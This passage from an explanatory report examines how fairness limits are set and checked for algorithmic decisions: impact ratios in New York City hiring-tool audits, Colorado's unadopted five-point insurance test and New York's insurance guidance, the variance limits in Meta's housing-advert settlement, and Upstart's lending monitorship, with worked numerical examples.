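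The law also leaves open how many low ratios should fail an audit. An auditor who required at least 0.8 for every category would have failed more than half of these audits, but would have failed none by comparing only men and women, because every ratio below 0.8 came from a comparison by race or by race and sex together. When Gerchick and colleagues treated the results by sex, by race and by combination as separate sets, 23% of the sets had at least one ratio below 0.8. In 41% of those, a group of non-white applicants had a rate below four-fifths of the rate for white applicants. The others had no clear pattern.

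These figures don't show whether the differences are statistically significant, and some low ratios may be based on only a few people. The researchers also had to leave out two HackerRank tools, one of which detects plagiarism, because being selected by them counts against the applicant, so a high ratio means something different.

### Missing data could reverse a pass

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. In several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Auditors leave them out of the ratios and report only how many there were.

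Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing people could move each ratio. Suppose a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and there are *x* applicants whose group is unknown. If all of the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its selection rate would lie between these limits:

s ÷ (a + x) and (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected every applicant whose group is unknown, and the upper limit assumes that it selected them all. Other groups' rates stay the same. In the first section's example, the system selected 500 of 1,000 people in group A and 420 of 1,000 in group B, so B's ratio was 0.84. With another 100 people of unknown group, B's ratio could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.95. Adding 51 would be enough to bring the lower limit below 0.8.

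On this basis, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8, including those that were already below it. This is a worst case, because the unknown applicants can't all belong to every group at once. The share fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones. They doubt that this assumption holds in practice, since people who decline to state their race may differ from those who state it.

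Auditors could narrow the range with data they often already have, because the tool also gave results for applicants whose group is unknown. Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing the selection rate for these applicants. If the tool in the example selected 46 of the 100 applicants whose group is unknown, and A's rate stays at 50%, B's ratio must lie between just under 0.80 and 0.89. This would rule out most of the alarming possibilities, but a company close to its limit would still have an uncertain result.

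### How auditors filled the gaps

For *Auditing Work* (2024), the companion to the Cornell study, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other specialists between July and December 2023. Most supported the law's aims but thought it a weak way to protect applicants. They disagreed about whether auditors should advise clients on fixing a tool. Some believed auditors should only assess it, while others sold such advice. A few helped companies become "audit ready" and avoided calling themselves auditors.

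Auditors had problems with the data before they could calculate a ratio. Employers must have the audit done, but vendors usually hold the data, and some were reluctant to share it. The guidance on choosing data was so thin that, one auditor said, "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditor added that they would never do so. But if one set of records gives a ratio of 0.75 and another gives 0.85, the choice of records affects the result more than the choice of pass mark.

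DCWP prohibits auditors from guessing applicants' race or sex, but interviewees said people still inferred both from names. One client with no data on gender assumed equal numbers of men and women because the national population is almost evenly split.

Another complaint concerned the reference group. In older disparate-impact work, analysts decide which group to protect before they look at the results, whereas New York's formula compares every group with whichever has the highest selection rate. One auditor thought this ruined the test's statistical validity, and a small group can indeed have the highest rate by chance. Suppose that a tool selects half of every group in the long run, and that a sample of 800 applicants includes one group of 20. About 13% of the time, the tool will select 13 or more of those 20, a rate of at least 65%. The other applicants, selected at around 50%, then have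 a ratio of about 0.77 or lower and appear to be at a disadvantage.

Some auditors depart from the formula, which compares each group with the one that has the highest rate and so can't produce a ratio above 1. Gerchick and colleagues found a ratio above 1 in 54% of audits, so those auditors must have compared groups with something else. One audit seems to have used the highest rate among groups that made up more than 2% of the data. Ruling out small groups as the comparison is sensible, but it means that two auditors can calculate different ratios from the same data.

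Most of the audits with ratios above 1 came from DCI Consulting Group. Its 2023 audit for Burlington, a US retailer, shows how many criteria an auditor may have to choose. Burlington used HireVue's software to assess candidates for allocation analyst jobs and sort them into three tiers. DCI calculated the ratios twice, first counting the top two tiers as selected and then only the top tier. It also combined data by a procedure under which the comparison group did not always have the highest rate. A reader who wants to apply 0.8 therefore needs to know which tiers Burlington invites to the next stage.

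Another auditor, BABL AI, went further and stated that a tool had "passed" various standards. It did so in its 2023 and 2024 audits of a model that the vendor Eightfold uses to match candidates to jobs, although demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which BABL AI had failed a tool in any respect. That could reflect careful clients or unpublished failures as easily as a lenient auditor.

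The meaning of such a pass depends on the audit's criteria. Lam and colleagues (2024), who have published audits under the law, describe theirs in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*. They drew the criteria from the law's text and their own experience of testing for bias and assessing ethical risks, and designed them to establish whether a tool meets the law's requirements. Those requirements don't set a minimum ratio, so a reader can't assume that "passed" means every group reached 0.8.

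### Enforcement and the rules in 2026

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) can act against an employer that has no audit or fails to give notice. It refers discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights, so even a very low impact ratio is outside its authority.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the system "ineffective". When callers tested the city's 311 helpline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. The department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

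In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt report that the 17 involved the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. None of these categories concerns the size of a disparity. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, which conducts such audits and so has an interest in how strictly the city checks them. They also note that the 32 companies came from lists published by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The comparison therefore covers only employers that had published something.

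DLA Piper expects stricter enforcement, and DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, review audits more closely and make more use of the city's technical experts. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to research why it receives so few complaints, to set up ways to look for violations nobody has complained about, or to fully investigate all the problems the Comptroller found. DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. An employer that decides the law does not apply to it still runs little risk unless somebody complains.

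The main recent development under the law, among those Cunningham and Witt (2026) identified in an August overview for employers, was the Comptroller's review. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) has since ordered a study and a report on how the tools affect employees. The audit rules appear unchanged, as DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the city's page for the rule, still lists the version that took effect on 5 July 2023 as the adopted one.

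## Insurance regulators: a drafted limit in Colorado, none in New York

Colorado's insurance regulator went further than New York City by proposing a numerical threshold. Its 2023 draft rule would have required life insurers to investigate any statistically significant racial gap in approval rates of 5 percentage points or more. As of June 2026, the state had not adopted the draft. In 2024 guidance, New York State's insurance regulator said it expects insurers to measure disparities but left them to decide how large a disparity is acceptable.

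### Colorado's law and the rules under it

Colorado's SB 21-169, passed in 2021, prohibits unfair discrimination in insurance. It also restricts insurers' use of external consumer data, such as credit scores, purchasing habits and home ownership, and of algorithms and models that use such data. The official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021), lists the protected characteristics as race, colour, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity and gender expression.

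The Colorado Division of Insurance explained its plans to other states' regulators in an October 2023 presentation, *SB21-169 and Life Insurance*. The law covers life, car, home and health insurance, and practices from marketing to claims. Insurers must test whether their external data and models produce unfair outcomes, but they don't have to ask customers about race or any other protected characteristic. Life insurers may keep using medical and family history that bears directly on life expectancy.

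The Division must consult insurers, consumer representatives and others before it makes rules for any type of insurance. It started with life insurance in February 2022, held seven meetings, and split the work into two rules. The first, on governance, took effect in November 2023 and covers areas such as board oversight and record keeping. The second was the draft on testing, which the Division released for comment on 28 September 2023.

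### The draft test

The draft, whose title begins *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, applies to life insurers that use external data, directly or through a model, to decide whom to cover and at what price.

An insurer would start by estimating each applicant's race from their name and address, with a method called Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG). Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, set out the formula, which in simplified form is:

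P(race | names, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(first name | race) × P(area | race)

Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white. Suppose also that the applicant's first name is twice as common among Black people as among white people, and that a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's area. The odds that the applicant is Black are then 2 × 3, or 6 to 1, which is a probability of about 86%. The draft uses four categories: Hispanic, Black, Asian Pacific Islander and white.

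The insurer would then run two tests every year:

| | Approvals | Premiums |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Approved or denied | Premium per $1,000 of cover |
| Method | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
| Significance condition | Differs from the rate for white applicants, p < .05 | Differs from the rate for white policyholders, p < .05 |
| Size condition | Gap of 5 percentage points or more | At least 5% above the average for all policies |

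The draft lets insurers control for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use, so the regressions compare people who are alike in these respects. For approvals, the gap is the "marginal effect" of race, the difference in the chance of approval that remains after these controls. Testing continues only if a result meets both conditions.

Suppose an insurer approves 90% of white applicants and 84% of Black applicants, and the control variables don't change the gap. The 6-point gap exceeds the five-point threshold. But with 1,000 white and 50 Black applicants, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 17% of the time, so the result is not significant and testing ends. With ten times as many applicants in each group, the same gap is clearly significant and the insurer must keep testing. A small insurer's gap might still become significant eventually, because the test data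 go back to when it first used external data, so the sample grows each year.

The impact ratio in this example is 84 ÷ 90, or 0.93, which passes even at a threshold of 0.9. If the insurer approves 90% of white applicants, it breaches the four-fifths rule only when its approval rate for Black applicants falls below 72%, whereas the Colorado draft calls for further testing at 85%. As in the earlier examples with high selection rates, the ratio also does not reflect a large difference in rejections, as the insurer turns away Black applicants 1.6 times as often as white applicants.

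The premium test is looser than it appears because its two conditions use different reference values. Suppose white policyholders pay $2.00 per $1,000 of cover and Black policyholders pay $2.12, which is 6% more. If white people hold 80% of the policies and Black people hold 20%, the average is $2.024. Black policyholders pay only 4.7% more than the average, so the insurer stops testing.

### What happens above the line

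An insurer that exceeds either limit must find out which variables contribute to the gap. It fits one model with all its external and traditional underwriting variables, then a second that adds estimated race, and compares the coefficients. A drop in the coefficient on credit score from 0.50 to 0.48, for example, suggests that credit score was partly standing in for race. Under the draft, any such difference makes an external variable, and the model that uses it, unfairly discriminatory. The insurer must then immediately start fixing the problem and test whether the fix worked. A change in the coefficient on a traditional factor, such as medical history, has no consequence.

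This last test has no tolerance. The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) pointed out in its comments on the draft that adding a variable to a regression often changes the existing coefficients. An insurer with a 5-point gap would therefore almost certainly have to change its model if it used any external variable correlated with race, while one with a 4.9-point gap would have nothing more to do.

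Huang and Hooker compared coefficients in a similar way for 34 car insurers in Illinois. They found a statistically significant shift at all 34, but only 16 of the shifts exceeded the limit they had set. Without a tolerance, a rule that counts any difference would catch every company. Their data covered zip codes rather than individual customers, so the figures illustrate the method and are not findings against particular insurers.

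Adding an ordinary significance test to this step would not solve the problem. The usual formula treats the two regressions as independent, although both use the same prices, and it flagged none of the 34 insurers. Huang and Hooker also found a problem with the draft's p < .05 condition for premiums. A pricing algorithm gives the same customer the same price every time, so the differences a regression can't explain come from the auditor's simplified model of the prices, not from chance. In Illinois, correcting for this changed the standard errors, which the significance test relies on, by a factor of up to 2.6 in either direction.

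### No published reason for five

The draft contains no explanation of why its limit is 5 points or 5%. The slides from the Division's presentation two weeks later omit the limit. They go directly from a statistically significant difference to the test of individual variables, with no condition on the size of the difference.

In April 2022, the Colorado Division of Insurance announced a partnership with ORCAA, an algorithm auditing firm run by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil (*Division of Insurance Partners with ORCAA to Protect Colorado Insurance Consumers*, 2022). ORCAA's own method is similar to the one in the draft. In a car insurance example in ORCAA's *Explainable Fairness* (2022), the auditor estimates the effect of race on an outcome after controlling for legitimate factors, and stops if the effect is "either very small or non statistically significant". The example gives no figure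 for "very small". The published documents do not reveal who turned a condition of this kind into the draft's 5 points, or on what evidence.

*Navigating Risk and Fairness in P&C Insurance with Algorithmic Auditing* (Nibbelin, 2026) reports on a later talk to actuaries in which O'Neil described the acceptable gap as something to negotiate. She said the regulator first judges whether a gap is acceptable. If it is not, the company proposes factors that might explain it. The auditor then measures the gap again after controlling for each factor the regulator accepts as legitimate, and the cycle repeats until the gap is acceptable or the company runs out of explanations. In car insurance, premium gaps between racial groups often persisted after controls for age, gender and type of vehicle, and people usually argued about whether credit scores and location were legitimate factors.

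The choice of controls can matter as much as the choice of a five-point limit. The Academy asked why the Colorado draft did not control for health history in the first tests, since life insurers may lawfully use it. If two groups of applicants differ in health, an insurer could cross the five-point limit for that reason alone, and the zero-tolerance test would then count against its external data.

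### Estimated race can move the line

BIFSG often mislabels individuals, which affects the measured gap. Xin and colleagues applied it to about 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where people report their race when they register. Of the voters it labelled Black, 74% had reported being Black and 22% white. Of those it labelled white, 86% had reported being white and 11% Black.

Errors of this size can hide the gap in the earlier example. Suppose the insurer approves 90% of white applicants and 84% of Black applicants, and labelling errors are unrelated to who gets approved. With the North Carolina error rates, and counting only these two groups, the insurer would measure approval rates of about 89.3% for people labelled white and 85.4% for people labelled Black. The measured gap would be about 4 points instead of 6, so the insurer would pass. The true gap would have to reach about 7.5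 points for the insurer to measure 5. The figures would differ in Colorado, which has a different mix of groups.

However, the method's mistakes are systematic. It tends to assign people to whichever group dominates their neighbourhood, and neighbourhood also affects prices. When Xin and colleagues matched the voters to average car insurance premiums in their zip codes, the gap between Black and white voters was 29% larger with estimated race than with reported race, and still 28% larger after they controlled for age and gender. The premiums in the study varied only by zip code, age and gender, which probably makes neighbourhood matter more than it would in life insurance. But the study shows that if the gap measured with estimated race is 5 points, the true gap may be larger or smaller.

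They recommend treating such tests as a diagnostic tool rather than a definitive measure of discrimination. They also discuss having a trusted third party hold people's demographic data and run the comparison instead, so that the insurer never sees those data.

### What the industry and others said

The published comments are mostly about how to measure the gap, with little about the number itself. The American Academy of Actuaries said it had no "specific recommendation for a threshold" and offered to help the Division "establish a threshold", which suggests it did not regard five as settled. It also warned that sample size affects significance tests, particularly for small insurers with few applicants from some groups. Another objection was that the draft's "policy type" groups together products with different prices. If one group buys more of the expensive products, the insurer could fail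 the premium test even though it charges everybody the same price for the same product.

Holistic AI (2023) wanted insurers to use self-reported race where possible and to test for the other characteristics in the law. It suggested comparing each group with the one that has the highest rate, as New York City does, instead of always with white people. It also asked for independent testing, because the draft lets insurers test themselves. Holistic AI sells audits, so it would benefit from that change, but a company that tests itself against a precise limit has an incentive to choose testing methods that keep its results below that limit.

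The American Council of Life Insurers, the industry's trade association, called Colorado's approach "extremely prescriptive" in remarks quoted by InsuranceNewsNet's *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance*. The remarks appear to concern the separate governance rule. The association offered its own draft on testing in June 2024. According to comments by the American Academy of Actuaries (2024), the draft started with a screening test and gave insurers more freedom in how they inferred race. The Academy welcomed this freedom, partly because running several methods would show a range of plausible results. But the freedom would also let an insurer pick the method that gives the smallest gap, unless the rule required it to report the results of them all.

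The American Academy of Actuaries suggested that the new draft cover only variables "materially" contributing to a disparity. This would end the zero tolerance, though someone would then have to define "materially". After a meeting that September, the Academy (2024) also agreed with some participants that premiums are generally a poor outcome to test in life insurance, because premiums depend on many things besides the model.

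Consumer groups had welcomed the law itself. The Consumer Federation of America (2021) said that insurers would have to prove that their pricing did not discriminate unfairly against good drivers. The statement predates the draft by two years, so it does not cover the five-point limit.

### A rule that never arrived

In February 2024 the Division said it expected to publish a second draft in the "coming weeks" (Mondaq, 2024). Eighteen months later there had been no update, according to a summary by the law firm Debevoise, *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025).

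The Division extended the governance rule, Regulation 10-1-1, to car and health insurers from October 2025. They and life insurers must correct any unfair discrimination they detect under testing requirements "established by the Division", but the Division has not established any. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* (2026) reports that the Division confirmed this in a bulletin reissued on 10 June 2026. Until the Division adopts testing rules, insurers do not have to describe any such testing in their annual reports.

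The five-point limit therefore has no legal force, but the rest of the framework does. Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues (2025) explain in *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* that insurers still need policies and controls to determine whether their external data and models discriminate unfairly by race. Each insurer has to decide how large a disparity to tolerate, and the Division may never learn what it chose because the annual reports can leave out testing.

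### New York leaves the judgement to insurers

New York State's Department of Financial Services chose this arrangement deliberately. Its Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, issued on 11 July 2024, covers the use of AI and external consumer data to decide whom to insure and what to charge. The letter applies to insurers authorised in the state, health maintenance organisations and several other kinds of provider (Foley & Lardner, 2024). Insurers must also show that their data and models are actuarially valid, which roughly means that they predict insurance risk, according to Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services Adopts AI Guidance* (2024).

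Insurers in New York must document a three-step assessment, according to Alston & Bird (2024). PlainStamp's online summary, *NYDFS Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 (2024)*, describes the steps. The insurer first checks whether its system has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If it does, the insurer looks for a legitimate rationale, and then for a less discriminatory alternative. The metrics for the first step include the adverse impact ratio, the term used in insurance and lending for the impact ratio. The circular letter sets no value at which an effect becomes disproportionate.

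The steps resemble those of a disparate-impact lawsuit, except that the insurer carries out all of them itself. A plaintiff has good reason to argue that a disparity is large enough to need justifying, but an insurer has an incentive to decide that the effect is not disproportionate, because it can then skip the other two steps.

Under the letter, an insurer can use either the 0.8 minimum ratio from hiring or the 5-point limit from Colorado's draft. If it approves 90% of white applicants and 84% of Black applicants, its ratio of 0.93 passes the hiring test, and the assessment ends at the first step. Under the Colorado limit, the same insurer has to justify its 6-point gap and search for a better model.

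Only the Department can challenge the insurer's tolerance, because it supervises insurers and can examine what they have documented, but it would have to do so without a published number of its own. An individual customer can check much less. Debevoise notes that New York insurers must tell customers about all the information behind an adverse decision. This could help someone correct a mistake in their own record, but it would not tell them that the insurer turns away their group 1.6 times as often as another.

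## Meta's housing adverts and a limit agreed in a settlement

In June 2022 the US Justice Department and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, settled a case about who sees housing adverts on Meta's platforms. Meta agreed to make the audience that sees each advert resemble the audience eligible to see it. About six months later the two sides agreed how close the match had to be, and a court made those limits binding.

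### A case with no number to borrow

The Department of Housing and Urban Development opened the case in 2018 and in 2019 charged Meta with violating the Fair Housing Act, which prohibits discrimination in housing by race, sex and several other characteristics. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motion for Approval* (2022), filed together with Meta, summarises three allegations. The first was that advertisers could include or exclude people using categories related to protected characteristics. The second was that another tool used such characteristics to help find people similar to an advertiser's existing customers. The third concerned Meta's delivery algorithms, which predict who is likely to respond to an advert and use the prediction to decide who sees it. An advert for a flat could therefore reach mostly women or mostly white people, even if the advertiser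 had targeted everyone in a city.

Meta could deal with the first two by removing options and tools, but the third required a numerical limit, because personalised delivery nearly always produces some difference between the two audiences. The Fair Housing Act sets no limit on that difference, and the four-fifths rule covers employers' selection decisions, not advertising. Meta denied that the Act applied to this conduct. Because the case settled, no court decided how large a difference would be unlawful.

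The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) therefore defined what to measure and left the limits for later. If the parties had not agreed on them by the end of the year, the agreement would have lapsed and the dispute would have resumed. They reached agreement on 9 January 2023, after a short extension from the court.

### How the system works

Meta's tool for closing the gap is the Variance Reduction System. "Variance" here means the difference between two audiences, not the statistical measure.

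The system starts with the eligible audience, which is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting choices and has seen at least one advert of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Each person counts in proportion to the number of adverts they saw in that time, so someone who saw 200 counts 20 times as much as someone who saw 10. Meta estimates the make-up of this audience from a sample of users.

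The outside reviewer's first report, Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), describes these weights as counting only housing adverts. That may be loose wording, but if it is accurate, a group that had seen few housing adverts under the old algorithm would count for less in the baseline, and the system would preserve some of the skew it was supposed to remove.

Once enough people have seen an advert, the system counts its impressions, meaning the number of times it appeared on someone's screen, and works out each group's share. Users state their sex in their profiles. Meta estimates race from surname and location, much as in Colorado's draft but without first names, and sorts people into white, Black, Hispanic and other. It also adds random noise to protect privacy. The variance is then:

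variance = ½ × the sum over all groups of |share of eligible audience − share of impressions|

Suppose men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, but men receive 40% of the impressions and women 60%. The variance is ½ × (10 + 10), or 10%. This is the smallest share of impressions that would have to move from one group to another for the split to match the eligible audience.

The system narrows the gap by changing bids. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain that adverts compete in an auction each time Meta can show one to a user. An advert's score is its bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will respond, plus a rating of the advert's quality. The system multiplies the bid by a further factor. If an advert has reached too few men, for example, the system can raise the bid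 for viewers who are likely to correct the balance, or lower it for others.

A machine learning model sets the direction of each change using the latest variance and a numerical summary of the viewer. It does not receive the viewer's sex or race, but *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if the system succeeds, it has the same effect as using those characteristics directly.

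### The agreed limits

In a joint letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) and Meta set out the share of housing adverts that had to stay within each limit:

| Impressions | Characteristic | Variance limit | By 30 April 2023 | By 31 August 2023 | By 31 December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 | Sex | 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% |
| More than 1,000 | Sex | 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% |
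| More than 1,000 | Estimated race | 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% |
| More than 1,000 | Estimated race | 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| At least 300 | Sex | 10% | 80.6% | 84.8% | 90.2% |
| At least 300 | Sex | 5% | 68.5% | 73.4% | 78.3% |
| At least 300 | Estimated race | 10% | 69.7% | 74.0% | 80.1% |
| At least 300 | Estimated race | 5% | 48.5% | 52.6% | 56.8% |

The December 2023 targets then applied until the agreement's end date, 27 June 2026.

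Adverts with fewer than 300 impressions were exempt. The letter gives no reason, but a good one would be that adverts with few impressions can easily exceed the limit by chance. If men and women are equally likely to receive each impression, an advert with 100 impressions will exceed the 5% limit about 27% of the time. The figure falls to about 7% with 300 impressions and 0.1% with 1,000.

The tolerance combines a limit for each advert with a share of adverts that may exceed it. Under the final targets, out of every 1,000 housing adverts with more than 1,000 impressions, 190 could exceed 10% for race and 390 could exceed 5%. For sex, 83 could exceed 10% and 155 could exceed 5%. New York City never specified how many low ratios should fail an audit, whereas this settlement sets exact shares. However, it doesn't limit how far the permitted adverts can exceed these levels, so an advert that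 only men saw would not put Meta in breach if enough other adverts complied.

The 10% limit is more lenient than the four-fifths rule. In the example with men and women, men receive 0.8 times their share of the eligible audience and women 1.2 times theirs, which gives a ratio of 0.67. At a variance of 5%, the ratio is 0.82, which meets a pass mark of 0.8 but not one of 0.9. The limit protects small groups even less. If Black users make up 8% of an eligible audience and the advert reaches none of them, the variance is 8%, which is within the limit.

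The letter gives no reason for the values either. While Meta was developing the system, it met the department every month to report on its tests and prepare proposed targets. The targets are set to one decimal place and are looser for race, which is harder to measure. These details suggest that the targets came from forecasts of what the system could achieve, not from a judgement about how much skew is harmful, but nothing in the court papers confirms this.

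### Who chose, approved and checked the numbers

The two parties chose the numbers after the court approved the settlement on 27 June 2022, and the court later adopted their joint letter as an order. The U.S. Department of Justice memorandum describes a deferential standard, under which a judge asks whether a settlement is fair and reasonable and whether it would harm the public interest, but leaves policy choices to the government. The court's approval made the 10% limit enforceable, but it isn't evidence that 10% is the right limit.

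Guidehouse, a consulting firm, was the outside reviewer. Meta proposed the firm, the department consented, and Meta paid the fees. Every four months Meta reported its results, and Guidehouse had to verify them or explain why it could not. If Meta missed a target, it had to explain the likely cause and how it would fix the problem. After two misses in a row, the parties could start a dispute procedure that might end in court. Guidehouse had no say in the limits, whereas the monitor in the case of the lender Upstart chose the test.

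### What the reviewer found

Guidehouse verified that Meta had met its targets in each of the first five reporting periods, from January 2023 to August 2024. These are the shares of adverts within each limit in the first period and the fifth, the latter from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024):

| Impressions | Characteristic | Variance limit | January–April 2023 | May–August 2024 |
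|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 | Sex | 10% | 89.7% | 95.1% |
| More than 1,000 | Sex | 5% | 81.6% | 89.0% |
| More than 1,000 | Estimated race | 10% | 77.2% | 85.5% |
| More than 1,000 | Estimated race | 5% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| At least 300 | Sex | 10% | 87.6% | 93.7% |
| At least 300 | Sex | 5% | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| At least 300 | Estimated race | 10% | 75.6% | 83.8% |
| At least 300 | Estimated race | 5% | 52.1% | 64.0% |

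Meta passed the first assessment because the targets tightened in stages. Its results for early 2023 met all eight targets then in force but would have missed all eight final targets, one of them by only 0.2 points.

Guidehouse recalculated the shares from Meta's data and got exactly the same figures. This confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the data behind it, because Meta supplied only totals for each advert. To test the earlier steps, Guidehouse made up a population of about 10,000 people and a set of adverts, which both firms processed.

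The privacy noise made Meta look worse on average. Without it, 96.0% of the made-up adverts were within the 10% limit for race, compared with 85.3% with it. When Meta processed the same data 30 times, the noise made one advert's variance range from 2.9% to 26.3%.

The rule for assigning race had a much bigger effect. Meta puts a person in a racial group if the estimated probability is above 50%. When Guidehouse used 60% instead, without the noise, the share of made-up adverts within the 10% limit fell from 96.0% to 59.5%, and the share within the 5% limit fell from 54.2% to 12.9%. Guidehouse accepted Meta's choice because 50% is common practice, although it cited 50% to 60% as a range that balances accuracy well against the number of people classified. Real adverts may be less sensitive to the cut-off, but in mid-2024 Meta beat its race targets by only 3.7 to 7.8 points, so a different cut-off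 might have made it fail.

The U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc*, was last updated in January 2025 and lists five reports. Meta said in December 2023 that it would post future reports on its own page, but a July 2026 copy of that page has no updates after December 2023. Neither page covers Meta's results for the last 22 months of the agreement's term. The agreement required Meta to run the system only during that term, and neither page makes clear whether Meta has kept it running since.

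### What researchers found wrong with the limits

Imana and colleagues object that the settlement counts impressions instead of people. In their example, an advert shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has no variance by sex if the eligible audience is evenly split. They recommend counting how many different people in each group see the advert.

They also object that every advert counts equally towards the target, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. Meta could therefore meet the target with small adverts and leave the largest ones skewed. To estimate how much this might matter, the researchers used a sample of nearly 33,000 political adverts, because Meta publishes data on those. The target allows 19% of adverts to exceed the 10% limit for race, and the largest 19% in the sample had 79% of all the impressions.

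The settlement permits this, but there is no evidence that Meta did it. The reviewer's figures are slight evidence against it, since adverts with more than 1,000 impressions did better than the wider group. But little can be inferred from them about adverts with millions of impressions. Imana and colleagues suggest setting a separate target for each size of advert and having the reviewer check which adverts fail.

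Their third objection is that a company can close a gap by showing the advert to fewer people in the group that sees it most, without reaching anyone new in the other group. To find out what happens in practice, they ran 36 pairs of identical adverts, each with a budget of $20 for 24 hours. One advert in each pair carried the housing label that switches the system on. The adverts were about hair products, golf, universities, insurance and financial services rather than housing, because Meta prohibits housing adverts without the label.

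The system reduced the skew. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. The researchers had to estimate the eligible audience from the average results of the adverts that used the system, which makes those adverts look closer to the target. But the numbers of people Meta had matched to their mailing lists gave nearly the same estimate, so this bias probably doesn't explain the result. For sex, the variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without the system.

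The system brought this improvement, but on average, adverts that used it reached 9.8% fewer people, and advertisers paid 12% more for each thousand people reached. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product advert, both groups saw it less.

The researchers then divided the $20 equally among four separate campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Compared with Meta's system, this usually reached more people in every group at a lower cost. They don't present it as a finished solution, and equal spending doesn't guarantee equal impressions. It would also mean spending money explicitly by race, which Meta designed its system to avoid. But the test shows that meeting the limits does not necessarily mean reaching fewer people.

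In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Austin (2023), then a vice president at Meta, defended the system in general terms. He wrote that approaches to algorithmic fairness were still evolving and that the company could not wait for a consensus before acting. That is a reasonable case for adopting an imperfect metric in 2023, but it predates the research and doesn't address the specific objections to impressions, large adverts or cost.

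In October 2023, Meta also voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, which the settlement's limits did not cover. Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product advert three times under each label. With the housing label, 43% to 44% of the audience was Black, close to the estimated eligible share of 42%. With the job or credit label, the share was 55% to 60%, compared with 60% to 65% with the system off. This is a small test of one advert, but the variance stayed above 10% in every run with the job or credit label, where Meta had no agreed limit to meet.

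## Upstart's lending model and the monitor's choice of limits

Upstart runs an online platform that uses machine learning to decide who gets a consumer loan and at what interest rate, while partner banks and investors supply the money. In December 2020 it agreed to let a law firm, Relman Colfax, test its model for discrimination. The firm chose an impact ratio of 0.90 as its limit for approvals, and Upstart adopted it. The firm also set a limit on how much accuracy Upstart should give up to reduce a disparity, but Upstart rejected that limit.

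### The agreement and the monitor's powers

Upstart's model combines credit records with information about applicants' education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a non-profit, argued in a report that such data made loans more expensive for people who had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges. Upstart disputed this. The Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, pressed the company for information, and the three then agreed to appoint a monitor. Upstart denied wrongdoing, but before testing began it stopped grouping colleges by their students' admission test scores and used graduates' incomes instead. It adjusted those incomes so that colleges serving mainly one minority group counted, on average, the same as other colleges.

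The NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) gave the monitor, Relman Colfax, more power than the reviewer had in Meta's case. That reviewer only checked numbers that others had agreed on. Relman Colfax chose the tests after consulting the parties, could change them later, and had the final say over its reports. Upstart promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations within a commercially reasonable time. It also paid the monitor's fees, up to $1.75 million, but the fees could not depend on the findings.

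If Upstart refused a recommendation, though, the other two parties could only end the agreement, which would free them to sue over the lending itself. They could not ask a court to enforce the recommendation. The contract also barred the monitor from publishing Upstart's specific test results, so the public reports show which groups fell below the limit but not how far below. Finally, the contract called for alternatives that "maintain the Model's predictiveness" but did not specify how much accuracy a model could lose and still qualify.

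### A ratio of 0.90 for approvals

The second of the monitor's four public reports, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), sets out the tests. For approvals, the monitor used the adverse impact ratio, which divides a group's approval rate by that of a fixed comparison group, such as white applicants or men. Unlike New York City's impact ratio, this one can exceed 1. For interest rates, it used the standardised mean difference:

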